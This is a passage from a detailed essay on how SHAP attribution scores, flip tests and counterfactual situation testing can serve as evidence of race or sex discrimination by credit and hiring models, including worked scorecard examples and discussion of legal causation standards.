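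Bordt and colleagues are right that no single explanation of a complex model is the true one, but a legal claim often makes some comparisons more relevant than others. If a woman alleges sex discrimination, a lender that compares her only with other women has not answered the allegation, even if it calculated the attributions carefully. Choosing the right comparison is harder when the model uses only proxies for sex, because the experts must first agree which other details should change along with her sex, and the law gives them much less guidance on this.

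## Computing the score and checking that it holds

An expert who can run the model must still make several choices before computing an attribution score, and each can change the score for a protected attribute even if no one makes a mistake. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) reviews 105 works on these methods and concludes that no method is free of assumptions. It proposes a ten-item checklist of what an expert should disclose, starting with the output the expert chose to explain.

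### The output

For the hypothetical lender, the expert can explain either the risk points or the refusal. A group member with a missed payment and low debt has 55 points and needs fewer than 50 for approval. An explanation of the points attributes 45 to the missed payment and 10 to group membership. In an explanation of the refusal, neither factor reaches 50 alone, so whichever the calculation adds second turns the approval into a refusal. Averaging over both orders attributes half of the refusal to each. A juror who hears "one half" may think that race was half the lender's reason, but the figure only means that the refusal needed both factors.

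Many credit models work in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of default divided by the probability of repayment. Suppose group membership adds 0.5 to the log-odds. That would raise a 10 per cent risk of default to 15.5 per cent, and a 50 per cent risk to 62.2 per cent. An expert who reports only "0.5" therefore tells the court very little about how much either person's risk changed.

The safest choice is to explain the number the lender compared with its threshold, converted to a probability if necessary. If the claim concerns an interest rate, the expert should explain the rate.

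### The baseline

For a model that only adds weighted features, a feature's score is its weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the baseline average. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) note in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that under the interventional version of SHAP, explained below, this formula holds even when features are correlated. On the lender's original card, group membership has a weight of 10, and its value is 1 for members and 0 for everyone else.

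| Baseline | Average for group membership | Member's score | Non-member's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A non-member | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| A population that is 40% members | 0.4 | 6 | −4 |
| Members only | 1 | 0 | −10 |

The lender's penalty is the same in every row. The member's score falls to 6 in the second row because the penalty for group membership averages 4 points in that population. It falls to 0 in the third because everyone in the baseline receives the full 10-point penalty.

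The difference between the member's score and the non-member's is 10 whichever baseline the expert uses. An expert can therefore expose an uninformative baseline by scoring one member and one non-member against it and subtracting one score from the other. This check is exact for an additive scorecard, but if group membership interacts with other features, the difference can vary with the baseline, which is a good reason to report results for several baselines.

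Albini, Long and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations*, list the usual baselines for comparison: everyone in the training data, the people in it whose recorded outcome differs from the applicant's, or the people the model accepted. For applicants who want to know what to change, they propose a new baseline of accepted applicants who resemble the refused applicant. A customer with new accounts and no mortgage learns more from a comparison with similar customers who were accepted than from one with established homeowners.

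That advice can backfire in a discrimination case. If the software uses group membership to find similar people, most of the accepted applicants it selects for a member may also be members. If 90 of the 100 people selected are members, the score for group membership is 10 × (1 − 0.9) = 1. The expert should leave the protected attribute out of the search and report how many of the people selected belong to the group.

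Sarpong and Commey regard dependence on the baseline as a fault only if the expert conceals the choice or presents the result as the only correct answer. The legal claim also narrows the choice. A baseline applicant from outside the protected group with the same finances is closest to the comparison that disparate treatment and direct discrimination require, while a population baseline helps describe how the model treats its applicants generally.

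### Correlated inputs

With a population as the baseline, the expert must also decide how to handle features that go together. Suppose the software keeps the applicant's postcode and fills in the other features from other people. It can draw on everyone, or only on people with the same postcode. Interventional Shapley values use everyone, and conditional Shapley values (also called observational) use only people who match the applicant on the features already fixed. The two versions put different quantities into the Shapley formula:

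$$v_{\text{int}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr]\qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr]$$

Here $f$ is the model, $x_S$ is the applicant's values on the features in $S$, $X$ is a person drawn at random from the population, and $\bar S$ is the features outside $S$.

Suppose a second lender's model uses only a flag for certain postcodes, which adds 10 points, and does not use group membership. All and only the group's members live in flagged postcodes, and they make up 40 per cent of the population. People get 4 points on average and a member gets 10, so there are 6 points to divide between group membership and the flag.

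Under the interventional method, changing group membership while leaving the flag alone has no effect on the output. Group membership gets 0 and the flag gets all 6. Under the conditional method, anyone who knows that a person is a member also knows that the flag is on, so the expected points rise from 4 to 10 at once. If the calculation adds group membership first, it gets the full 6. If the flag comes first, there is nothing left for group membership to add. The average is

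$$\phi_{\text{group}}=\tfrac12(10-4)+\tfrac12(10-10)=3$$

and the flag gets the other 3. Now compare this with a lender whose model reads group membership and ignores the postcode.

| What the model reads | Interventional: group | Interventional: postcode | Conditional: group | Conditional: postcode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group membership only | 6 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Postcode flag only | 0 | 6 | 3 | 3 |

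The two lenders have the same conditional scores but different legal positions. The first lender's formula includes the protected attribute, so in American law it falls under *Manhart*, the pension case. A claimant suing the second lender for disparate treatment would have to prove why it chose those postcodes. The interventional score is therefore the right evidence on whether the model itself used the attribute.

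The conditional score helps answer a different question, whether the model's output carries information about the group through other inputs. This is relevant to a proxy claim and can help a claimant find the practice to challenge as disparate impact or indirect discrimination. The score does not measure the harm. It is 3, but members average 10 more points than non-members, and the expert should report that gap directly. The score is also unstable. If the second lender's records included a branch code that also matched group membership perfectly, the conditional score for group membership would fall to 2, although nobody's points had changed. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, a 2020 critique of the method, describes this problem with duplicated features.

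Chen and colleagues tested both methods on real records. They trained a model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, leaving out body mass index. The interventional method assigned no credit to body mass index. The conditional method assigned it some, because it correlates with the features the model did use. They also trained a model to predict loan defaults and reset each borrower's features to the average, starting with the highest-scoring feature. The predicted risk fell much further when they followed the interventional ranking than when they followed the conditional one.

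They conclude that the choice depends on whether the analyst wants to explain a particular model or a pattern in the world. Other researchers disagree about how general that answer is. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) argues on causal grounds that the interventional method is conceptually right. *shapr* (2025), which describes software for conditional values, warns that the interventional method can mislead when features depend heavily on each other.

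Chen and colleagues' reasoning supports using the interventional method to test a claim that a lender's model used race, because the lawsuit is about one model. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, warn that giving credit to a feature the model doesn't use can mislead a fairness review. In their diabetes model, seven of the ten features had no effect on the output, but the conditional method gave all seven credit.

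The interventional method has its own weakness. To compute the second lender's scores, the software has to invent members who live outside the flagged postcodes, although there are none. This is harmless on a scorecard, where the flag is worth 10 points for anyone, but a more complicated model may behave erratically on combinations that were not in its training data, and the attribution scores will include that behaviour. The expert should say how many of the combinations are implausible and whether leaving them out changes the result.

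*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers a third option, which separates a feature's direct effect on the output from its effect through other features. It requires a diagram of what causes what, so opposing counsel can challenge the diagram as well as the score.

The name of the software often does not identify the method an expert used. Sarpong and Commey refer to both interventional and conditional versions of TreeSHAP, the SHAP variant for tree models. They recommend using the interventional version by default for tabular data and discussing the conditional version where features are structurally connected.

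### Encoding and grouping

A model can take a person's age as a number or as a band such as 40 to 49. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, examined how much such choices affect SHAP values. They used 2018 census records from Virginia, 46,144 for predicting whether someone earned more than $50,000 and 25,524 for predicting whether someone had public health insurance. Their models were boosted trees, which are common in lending.

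Replacing exact age with 12 bands of equal width, while keeping the model fixed, lowered one person's score for age from 0.99 to 0.37 and moved age from the most important feature to the fifth. In a larger test on the income data, with the model retrained for each set of bands, age moved by as many as 20 places in the importance ranking for some people. Where age had been the most important feature, it often dropped by three to five places.

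Retraining produces a different model, so part of the movement in those results may reflect a real drop in the model's reliance on age. The income data also has only eight features, so a feature can move 20 places only if the ranking counts the separate columns that the software creates from categories such as occupation. A court should give more weight to a change in the score itself than to a change in rank.

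The results for race are harder to discount. When Hwang and colleagues merged White and Black people into one category in the insurance data, the importance of race fell almost to zero. An explanation that uses merged categories can't show a difference between White and Black applicants, even if that difference is what the lawsuit is about.

In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) ran a more tightly controlled test on 1994 census data. He trained one model, froze it, and explained its predictions for the same 120 people, first with exact ages and then with ages grouped into three, five or ten bands. He also reran the software with nothing changed to measure how much the scores moved by chance. With SHAP, banding moved the score for age 2.4 to 59 times as much as chance did, and three wide bands had the largest effect. The predicted class changed for no more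 than 5.8 per cent of people.

The order of the features barely changed in Patel's test, and typically the same three stayed at the top. He ranked 12 whole features instead of the split columns, which may partly explain why his results differ from those of Hwang and colleagues. Banding may not matter if the dispute is over whether age was among the main reasons for a decision, but it does matter if an expert testifies that age lowered the applicant's score by a specific number of points.

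The expert should explain the features as the deployed model received them. If the model splits race into several yes-or-no columns, the score for race has to include all of them. If "White: no" gets 4 points and "Black: yes" gets 6, the score for race is 10, and a chart that lists the columns separately understates it. Switching all the columns together is better still, because switching them one at a time creates records marked both White and Black, or neither. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* avoids this problem by treating the encoding step as part of the model.

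### Samples

Software often estimates the score from a sample of the baseline population. On the lender's original card, the estimate for group membership is 10 times the share of non-members in the sample. Its standard error, the typical size of the chance variation, is

$$\mathrm{SE}=10\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{K}}$$

where $p$ is the share of members in the population and $K$ is the number of people sampled. With $p=0.4$ and $K=100$, the standard error is 0.49 points, so about 95 per cent of runs would return a score between 5 and 7. With 1,000 people the range narrows to between 5.7 and 6.3.

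If the model has too many inputs for the software to evaluate every subset of features, it has to sample them, which adds a second source of error. The exact calculation for tree models removes that error but not the error from sampling the baseline.

Chance variation between runs can change which feature ranks first. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* tested this with five runs for each person, using 100 baseline people each time. On one set of consumer credit records, with a neural network, the top feature differed in 42.9 per cent of the pairs of runs. On a smaller German credit dataset, it stayed the same about 96 per cent of the time. Rankings were not reliably more stable when the model's prediction was confident. Features with nearly equal scores swap places easily, so an expert can't infer from one stable case that the next will be stable.

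Scores can become more repeatable without becoming more accurate. Replacing the 100 sampled people with 100 typical profiles, each summarising a cluster of similar people, made the runs agree better, but it also in effect changed the baseline. In one test with a decision tree on the credit records, the top three features differed substantially from those based on the full population in 89 per cent of comparisons with the profiles, compared with 6 per cent with random sampling.

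Computing time is a poor reason to run the calculation only once in an individual case. One configuration took about 24 hours to explain predictions for 9,000 people, or roughly ten seconds each. At that rate, an expert could repeat the calculation for one refused applicant 100 times in under 20 minutes.

### Disagreement between methods

Sarpong and Commey report an earlier comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median correlation between two methods' rankings of the features was below 0.5. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. Opposing counsel can use that figure to challenge attribution evidence, but it reflects both real conflict and differences in what the methods measure. For example, the second lender's interventional score of 0 and conditional score of 3 are both correct.

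Sarpong and Commey propose a way to tell whether experts' attribution methods really disagree. The experts first confirm that they explained the same output and the same features. They compare their baselines and their treatment of correlated inputs, and then check how much of the difference sampling error could explain. The methods really disagree only if a gap remains after these checks.

LIME adds more chance variation than SHAP. In Patel's test, rerunning LIME with nothing changed reordered the features more than banding age did. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* also found SHAP more stable than LIME on artificial data. An expert who relies on LIME alone should have a reason for doing so.

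The same method can also give different scores for two models that make the same predictions, as *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports for SHAP. In the table's extreme example, the two lenders give every real applicant the same number of points, but their interventional scores are reversed. Even an expert who accurately fits a stand-in model to a lender's past decisions can therefore attribute to race what the lender based on postcode, or the reverse.

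### Scores from an interested party

Researchers have shown that developers can make explanations hide a model's reliance on a protected attribute. If a lender computes its own score for race and reports a low one, that score should therefore carry little weight until someone independent has reproduced it from the deployed model. A high score is more believable, because the lender had a strong reason not to report it.

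Popoola and Sheppard (2026) argue in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that explanations added after training can never certify that a model applies the same criteria to every group. This is a serious problem for a lender that offers such a certificate as its defence, but it matters less to a claimant, who needs to show only that one model relied on one attribute and can support the score with direct tests of the model.

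### A procedure for checking the score

The expert should choose the method before seeing any results. A written plan would name the output, the baselines, the treatment of correlated inputs, the grouping of features, the number of samples and the random seeds, which are the starting numbers that make a sampled calculation repeatable. Patel chose his settings and his thresholds for a large change in this way. If the expert later departs from the plan, he or she should report both results and explain why.

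Next, the expert should report scores for both members and non-members against several baselines. For the lender's card, these would include a non-member with the same finances, the whole applicant population and the accepted applicants. If members score 10 against one baseline and 6 against another, while non-members score 0 and −4, a reader can tell that the penalty is 10 points, which the 6 alone would not show.

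Because the scores are subject to sampling error, the expert needs to repeat the calculation with different seeds and different samples from the baseline. The report should give the range of the scores and how often the protected attribute ranked first, along with the average. If the score for race ranges from −1 to 3, the expert has not established whether race raised or lowered the model's output.

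The expert also needs to test the method on models whose reliance on the attribute is already known. One test adds 10 points for group membership to the deployed model's output. Against a population that is 40 per cent members, the interventional score for group membership should rise by 6, apart from sampling error. Another test runs the software on a card that uses only the postcode flag. If group membership scores 3 instead of 0, the software is using the conditional method, however it is labelled. Sarpong and Commey describe a similar protocol for text classifiers, in which researchers plant a known shortcut in the training data, confirm that the model uses it and check whether the method finds it.

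Such tests are necessary because a faulty explanation can look reasonable. Bordt and colleagues trained one model to classify breast tumours with 96 per cent accuracy and trained the same kind of model on random labels. The SHAP explanations of the two were hard to tell apart. Scores that add up to the model's output do not show that an explanation is sound, because SHAP always makes them add up. Patel's SHAP scores did so in all 3,240 explanations, including those in which the figure for age had changed greatly.

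Before relying on any of this, the expert must confirm that the model under examination is the one that made the decision. The best evidence is a hash, a short code computed from a file. If anything in the file changes, so does the hash. Patel recorded one for his model and checked it again after computing the explanations. In a lawsuit, the expert would compare the hash of the file the lender produced with one logged when the lender made the decision. If the lender kept no such record, the expert can rerun old applications and compare the results with the logged scores. A mismatch shows that something differs, but a perfect match isn't conclusive, because the postcode card would reproduce every score the group card had ever given. The expert should therefore also inspect which inputs the model reads.

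Finally, an independent expert should repeat the work from the model, the data and the written plan, without seeing the first expert's figures. The two should agree beforehand on how large a difference sampling error could explain. If their scores differ by more than that, such as 6 and 3 for the same group member, they can trace the difference to a particular setting, and the judge can decide which setting fits the claim.

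## Whether the score shows but-for causation

Suppose both sides' experts agree that a model takes group membership as an input and that the attribution score for that input is 10. For claims that require but-for causation, the claimant must still prove that the decision would have been different without that attribute, and the score alone can't prove this.

### Three refused applicants

On the original scorecard, the lender refuses anyone with 50 points or more. Two refused group members have the same group score of 10. Without those 10 points, the lender would still refuse the one with high debt but would approve the one with a missed payment, who can therefore prove but-for causation.

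Now suppose another lender has the same threshold but a model in which debt and group membership interact.

| | Low debt | High debt |
|---|---|---|
| Non-member | 20 | 40 |
| Member | 0 | 60 |

A member with high debt applies and the lender refuses her. The baseline is a non-member with low debt, who has 20 points. If the calculation switches group membership first, the total falls from 20 to 0. If it switches debt first, adding membership raises the total from 40 to 60. The average is

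$$\phi_{\text{group}}=\tfrac12(0-20)+\tfrac12(60-40)=0$$

Debt gets the whole 40-point difference between the applicant and the baseline. An expert who reported only these scores would suggest that membership played no part, but a non-member with the same high debt has 40 points and gets the loan.

| Applicant | Points | Group score | Points as a non-member | Decision as a non-member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
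| Original card, high debt | 60 | 10 | 50 | Refused |
| Original card, missed payment | 55 | 10 | 45 | Approved |
| Interacting card, high debt | 60 | 0 | 40 | Approved |

The Shapley formula explains the mismatch. But-for causation depends on a single bracket in the sum, the one in which every other feature already has the applicant's value:

$$v(N)-v(N\setminus\{i\})$$

That bracket has a weight of $1/n$, which is 50 per cent for a model with two features and 5 per cent for a model with 20. The other brackets describe people who share only some of the applicant's characteristics, such as a group member with low debt. Their differences can cancel or outweigh the legally relevant difference. On a scorecard that only adds points, every bracket for group membership has the same value, but someone still has to compare the new total with the threshold.

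### Dividing the refusal instead of the points

An expert might try to fix this by dividing credit for the decision among the features. *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (Albini, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) points out that SHAP normally explains the model's output, while a counterfactual explanation identifies a change that would reverse the decision. The paper proposes a version of SHAP that uses only the decision, with people who got the opposite decision as the baseline.

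This does better on the interacting card. The lender refuses only people who are members and have high debt, so each factor gets half of the refusal, and membership no longer looks irrelevant. But a factor can also get one half without being a but-for cause. Suppose a card gives 50 points for high debt and 50 for membership, and either is enough for refusal. The calculation credits whichever factor it adds first, so each again averages one half. If membership is removed from an applicant with both, the 50 points for debt remain and the lender still refuses.

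An example in Albini and colleagues has the same problem with more features. Put into lending terms, the lender refuses large loans to anyone who either belongs to the group or has both high debt and a missed payment. For an applicant who meets all four conditions, the size of the loan gets 7/12 of the refusal, group membership gets 3/12, and debt and the missed payment get 1/12 each. Group membership gets a quarter of the refusal even though the lender would still refuse this applicant as a non-member, because of the high debt and missed payment. Only a smaller loan would reverse the decision by itself, but a reader couldn't have inferred that from loan size having the largest share.

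### What the impossibility theorems prove

Bilodeau and colleagues address how general the problem is, which matters because a lender could object that these cards were invented to embarrass SHAP and that real models behave better. Their theorems apply to any attribution method that satisfies completeness and linearity, as SHAP and Integrated Gradients both do. Completeness, another name for local accuracy, requires the scores to add up to the difference from the baseline. Linearity requires that when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the score it would have had if its own function were the entire model.

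The theorems are about a user who sees only the scores and has to choose between two descriptions of the model near one person. For example, the output might stay flat as the person's age changes by a few years, or it might rise. Bilodeau and colleagues treat the choice as a hypothesis test. Its specificity is the probability of accepting the first description when it is true, and its sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true, in each case for the model on which the test does worst. Their main result is

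$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

If a rule for reading the scores is guaranteed to catch 90 per cent of models whose output rises with age, it can't be guaranteed to clear more than 10 per cent of those whose output stays flat. A user could match those rates by ignoring the scores and flagging 90 per cent of models at random.

A model with age as its only input shows why. The applicant is 60, the baseline person is 30, and the user wants to know what happens between 55 and 65. Completeness requires the score for age to equal the output at 60 minus the output at 30. One lender gives 20 points at every age from 55 to 65 and 10 points at 30, so the score is 10 even though the points don't change within the range. Another lender's points rise by 2 a year, from 10 at 55 to 30 at 65, and a 30-year-old gets 20. The score is then 0, even though being five years younger would halve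 the applicant's points. The general proof likewise keeps any chosen behaviour near the applicant and changes the model elsewhere until the score takes any chosen value. Linearity extends the argument to models with many inputs.

Opposing counsel should check the proof's assumptions before citing it. The feature must have a range of values around the applicant's, and the baseline must include someone outside that range. The type of model must also be able to combine any pattern near the applicant with straight-line segments elsewhere, as ordinary neural networks can. Bilodeau and colleagues say the proof would extend to features with more than a few separate values, but it doesn't cover a yes-or-no attribute. It also doesn't cover boosted trees, at least as the paper states the assumption about models, because a tree's output moves in steps. So the theorem doesn't literally apply in a typical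 credit case about race. The interacting card is better evidence there, because it uses a yes-or-no attribute and a tree model can reproduce it exactly.

The theorems also do not show that a particular score is wrong. They concern the worst case among all the models a type of software could produce, and an expert who proves that the lender's model only adds points has ruled out most of those. To test whether the problem arises only in unusually awkward models, Bilodeau and colleagues also studied simple curves of the form $ax^n-x$, with $a$ drawn at random from a normal distribution. At the point they examined, the score had the wrong sign for between a quarter and a half of the curves.

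They then trained neural networks on five tabular datasets, one about credit approvals, and three image datasets. They tested whether the scores showed if increasing or decreasing a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods, including LIME, sometimes did much better on the tabular data. These experiments used small changes and left out categorical features, so they are more relevant to a dispute over age or income than to one over race.

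Researchers, like lenders, may read too much into a Shapley value near zero. One study of cancer trials took such values as proof that certain eligibility rules had no effect on how well the treatment appeared to work. Bilodeau and colleagues show that values near zero don't prove this in general.

The result also depends on the baseline being some distance away. If the baseline is the legal comparator, the calculation becomes a flip test and the problem disappears.

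### The flip test

Running the model again is the remedy that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. For a feature with a range of values, they calculate how likely $n$ runs are to detect that the output is sensitive to it:

$$\text{sensitivity}=1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

Here $\delta$ is how far the feature may move, $\varepsilon$ is the smallest change in output that matters, and $L$ is a limit on how fast the output can change. With $L=1$, $\delta$ at 5 per cent and $\varepsilon$ at 1 per cent, five runs give a 92 per cent chance of detecting such a change. Testing ten features together takes about 20,000 runs. A tree model has no such limit because its output can jump, but an expert testing age can run the model at every whole number of years.

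A yes-or-no attribute needs only two runs. Writing $F$ for the lender's decision, the expert checks whether

$$F(\text{member},\,x_{\text{rest}})\neq F(\text{non-member},\,x_{\text{rest}})$$

where $x_{\text{rest}}$ stands for everything else in the record. For the three applicants above, the test gives no change, a change and a change, which matches the legal answer each time.

The employment case *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel*, quoted in a 2019 Phenomenal World essay, framed the issue this way before *Bostock*. Its central question was what the employer would have done "had the employee been of a different race" and everything else had stayed the same. A deployed model can apply the same rule to a record with only the race changed, whereas a human manager can't repeat a decision under the same conditions.

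The test changes the model's input, not the applicant's life history. *Correspondences between Privacy and Nondiscrimination* (Datta, Sen and Tschantz, 2018) distinguishes these two kinds of change mathematically. If someone's actual race had been different, their spouse, address and job would probably have been different too, but the value in the race column can change while the rest of the record stays the same. The expert therefore proves only that, given this record, the model's decision depended on that value.

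Some altered records describe people who don't exist, as do some of the combinations that SHAP creates. If a hiring model takes both sex and months of maternity leave, changing "female" to "male" creates a man who took maternity leave, and the model's output for him may be unreliable. The expert can also change the sex in the records of other rejected women who took no leave. That shows whether the model penalises women generally, but it doesn't prove what happened to the claimant.

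Race usually has more than two values, and a Black applicant's result may change when the expert enters "white" but not when the expert enters "Asian". Both results belong in the report. If the model is alleged to favour white applicants, the comparison with "white" is the relevant one, and the unchanged result for "Asian" doesn't negate it.

Changing one attribute at a time can also miss the effect of a combination. Suppose a card adds 10 points for being Black and 10 for being a woman, and a Black woman with a missed payment has 45 + 10 + 10 = 65 points. Changing only her race or only her sex leaves 55, and the lender still refuses her. Changing both leaves 45, and she gets the loan. Testing the traits separately would therefore not show but-for causation for either one. An expert should test changing both whenever the complaint alleges discrimination on both grounds, though counsel will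 have to persuade the court that the combination counts as one cause.

The flip test is weakest when the model doesn't use the attribute as an input. A lender whose model uses only a postcode flag will always pass, because the model has no input for group membership to change. If other inputs depend on the attribute, someone must decide whether to change those too, which makes the philosophical dispute over counterfactual tests a practical one.

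### Whether race or sex can change alone

Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that the counterfactual approach rests on a mistake about what race is. The title refers to a 1984 comedy sketch in which Murphy wears white make-up to find out how New York treats him as a white man. Résumé studies do something similar. In the best known, researchers sent employers résumés with either white-sounding or Black-sounding names, and those with white-sounding names got 50 per cent more calls for interview.

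Kohler-Hausmann accepts that such substitutions are possible in practice, but she objects that they treat race as a sign, such as skin colour or a name, that someone could attach to an otherwise identical person. In her view, slavery, segregation, immigration law and other institutions created racial categories and gave them their meaning. Race then affects how people understand a person's other traits, so two people can't be identical in every relevant way except race. She calls discrimination a "thick ethical concept", one that both describes an action and condemns it. To identify it, a court would need an account of what the racial category means socially and a theory of what fairness requires in that setting, because a difference between two outcomes would not be enough.

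In *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) apply the objection to the diagrams computer scientists use to analyse fairness. Such a diagram might have arrows from sex to choice of college department and from department to admission. It is useful only if sex is modular, meaning that someone could change it separately from the other items. If gendered expectations about education are part of what sex is as a social category, the diagram separates things that belong together.

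A common way around the problem is to study how employers respond to the race they perceive. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, describe this as the predominant view among causal inference researchers. Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, argue that it doesn't solve the problem, because if names and schools are part of what race is, then perceiving someone's race is closely connected to how one perceives their name and school.

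Mossé and colleagues defend the causal approach by putting race and its components in separate models at different levels of detail. They use the example of a bird trained to peck at anything red. Nobody can change an object from red to blue while leaving it crimson, so a single model can't treat colour and shade as things that can be changed independently. But one model can describe the effects of shades and another the effects of colours, with a mapping that assigns crimson and scarlet to red, and cyan and turquoise to blue. The mapping works if changing crimson to cyan has the same effect on the bird as changing scarlet to turquoise. In the same way, a detailed model could contain names, ancestry, appearance and schools, with a mapping from combinations of these to race. Changing someone's race then means changing enough of these details for the mapping to assign a different race.

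This reply shows that the social view of race does not make causal claims incoherent, but not that any particular test measures the effect of race. Mossé and colleagues say they have not defended the assumptions a test would need. One such assumption is that different ways of changing race have roughly the same effect. Replacing "Greg" with "Jamal" on a résumé might lower a score by less than replacing Harvard with Howard, a historically Black university. An expert with access to a hiring model can check this by making each change separately. If one change lowers the score by 2 points and the other by 9, a single figure for "the effect of race" would hide the difference.

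The other assumption is that the people being compared legally or morally deserve similar treatment. The decision in *Bostock* depended on which people to compare. The majority compared a man attracted to men with a woman attracted to men, and found that the employer would have kept the woman. The dissenters compared him with a woman attracted to women, whom the employer would also have dismissed. Both sides changed the employee's sex but disagreed about what to hold fixed. Dembroff and Kohler-Hausmann, in *Supreme Confusion About Causality at the Supreme Court*, call the but-for test inherently ambiguous.

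The same ambiguity can affect a flip test, depending on how the developer arranges the columns. Suppose two lenders each add 10 points for same-sex couples. One model uses the applicant's sex and the partner's sex, and adds the points when they match. The other uses the applicant's sex and a yes-or-no entry for "same-sex couple". The two models treat every real couple identically. But for a same-sex couple, changing the applicant's sex removes the 10 points in the first model and does nothing in the second, because the "same-sex couple" entry is still yes. After *Bostock*, an American expert should make the change on the original application and let the lender's software recalculate everything derived from it, because otherwise the developer's choice of columns could decide the case.

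The critics' objection has less force against a flip test than against a diagram of society. A model with a race column has a separate entry for race that someone can change, whatever race is in society. A model can also treat the same fact differently depending on race, as Kohler-Hausmann says people do. On the interacting card, high debt adds 20 points for a non-member and 60 for a member. The flip test detects that difference, while the attribution score for membership misses it. A claimant with such a result does not need to win the philosophical argument, because the Supreme Court has already adopted the counterfactual test.

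The objection is much stronger against a defendant who offers a flip test as proof that a model did not discriminate. An unchanged result shows only that changing the race entry made no difference while names, schools and employment histories stayed the same. If those are part of how race works in the labour market, the defendant has tested only a small part of its effect.

### Counterfactual situation testing

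Some researchers respond by changing the other inputs as well. *Mutatis Mutandis* (2024) contrasts the usual comparator, who differs from the claimant only in the protected attribute, with one whose other characteristics also change to reflect the attribute's influence on them. Constructing the second kind requires a causal model and, as the paper acknowledges, more imagination.

Alvarez and Ruggieri (2025), in *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, turn this idea into a procedure. In their example, a bank's model uses salary and account balance but not sex. It refuses a woman with a salary of $35,000 and a balance of $7,048. Traditional situation testing would look for men with similar figures. Alvarez and Ruggieri first use a causal model of how being a woman has lowered her salary and balance to calculate what she would have had as a man, which comes to $50,796 and $13,852. They then find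 a group of women similar to her and a group of men similar to this imagined man. The result is the difference between the two groups' refusal rates:

$$\Delta p=p_{\text{women}}-p_{\text{men}}$$

A positive difference in refusal rates indicates possible discrimination, and a confidence interval helps to judge whether the difference could be due to chance. In one case the bank refused 81 per cent of the women in the comparison and none of the men, and the lower end of the interval was 65 percentage points. That is convincing evidence of a pattern among cases similar to that of the woman concerned, provided the causal model is right.

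The researchers tested the method on 5,000 invented loan applications, including 1,712 from women. With 15 people in each comparison group, it flagged 288 women, while traditional situation testing flagged 55. The gap is unsurprising, because they had built the data so that being a woman lowered salary by an average of $15,000. They also used real records of 21,790 law school applicants, but applied their own admission formula based on grades and test scores. Among non-white applicants, the new method flagged 256 and the traditional one 33. Among women, the figures were 78 and 77, so adjusting for sex made almost no difference.

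The law school results are also relevant to the problem of combined attributes. Alvarez and Ruggieri found 8 non-white women flagged on both race and sex when they tested the two separately, and 130 flagged when they treated being a non-white woman as a single attribute. Separate testing is necessarily stricter because it requires two findings for each person. Even so, most of the 130 would not have been flagged on both grounds under the separate tests, mainly because those tests found little difference by sex.

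However, the method has a serious weakness as evidence of but-for causation, because it measures what happened to similar people, which may differ from what would have happened to the claimant. In the experiment, the bank approves a loan if salary plus five times the balance exceeds $225,000. The woman in the example totals $70,240, and the imagined man totals $120,056. Being a woman lowered her total by almost $50,000 in this model, but the bank would have refused her the loan even if she were a man.

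The published results contain the same mismatch in both directions. Alvarez and Ruggieri compared their method with counterfactual fairness, a simpler test that checks only whether the model would refuse the real woman and approve her imagined male counterpart. When they included the woman and her counterpart in their respective comparison groups, their method flagged 420 women and the simpler test flagged 376 of them. For the other 44, the bank approved every man in the comparison groups, including the women's own counterparts. The bank must have approved these 44 women too, or the simpler test would have flagged them. It may have discriminated against women similar to them, but they had no refusal of their own to challenge.

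In another case, the bank refused all 16 people in the woman's group and 15 of the 16 in the men's group. The one man it approved was her counterpart. If the causal model is right, being a woman was a but-for cause of her refusal, yet the difference between the groups is not statistically significant under this method. Significance matters when chance affects a decision, or when a court wants evidence of a pattern. A fixed formula always gives the same answer for the same inputs, so a claimant who can run it can show what it would decide without the results of 15 neighbours.

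Alvarez and Ruggieri designed the method for indirect discrimination in EU law and say that it provides only prima facie evidence, so the bank could still justify using salary and balance. The method suits that role better than proving but-for causation in an American disparate treatment case, where the lender would reply that the expert had changed three things instead of one. Alvarez and Ruggieri also assume that the people involved can agree on the causal model. Opposing parties in a lawsuit have strong reasons to disagree, because a claimant's expert who assumes a larger effect of sex on salary will find more discrimination.

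### What a non-zero score shows about a motivating factor

If an employer used the original card to screen job applicants, the applicant with high debt could win under Title VII's motivating-factor standard even though the flip test doesn't change her result. Her remedy would be limited.

The employer's best answer is that the 10 points made no difference to the outcome. Her debt alone brought her to the threshold, and if the expert attributes the refusal rather than the score, membership gets zero. But Congress provided that proof that the employer would have made the same decision anyway limits the remedies. If that proof also showed that the attribute was not a motivating factor, there would be no liability and so no remedies to limit. The claimant has the stronger argument when race was an input and the employer acted on the total, though a court might still want evidence that the extra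 points made a difference for some applicant.

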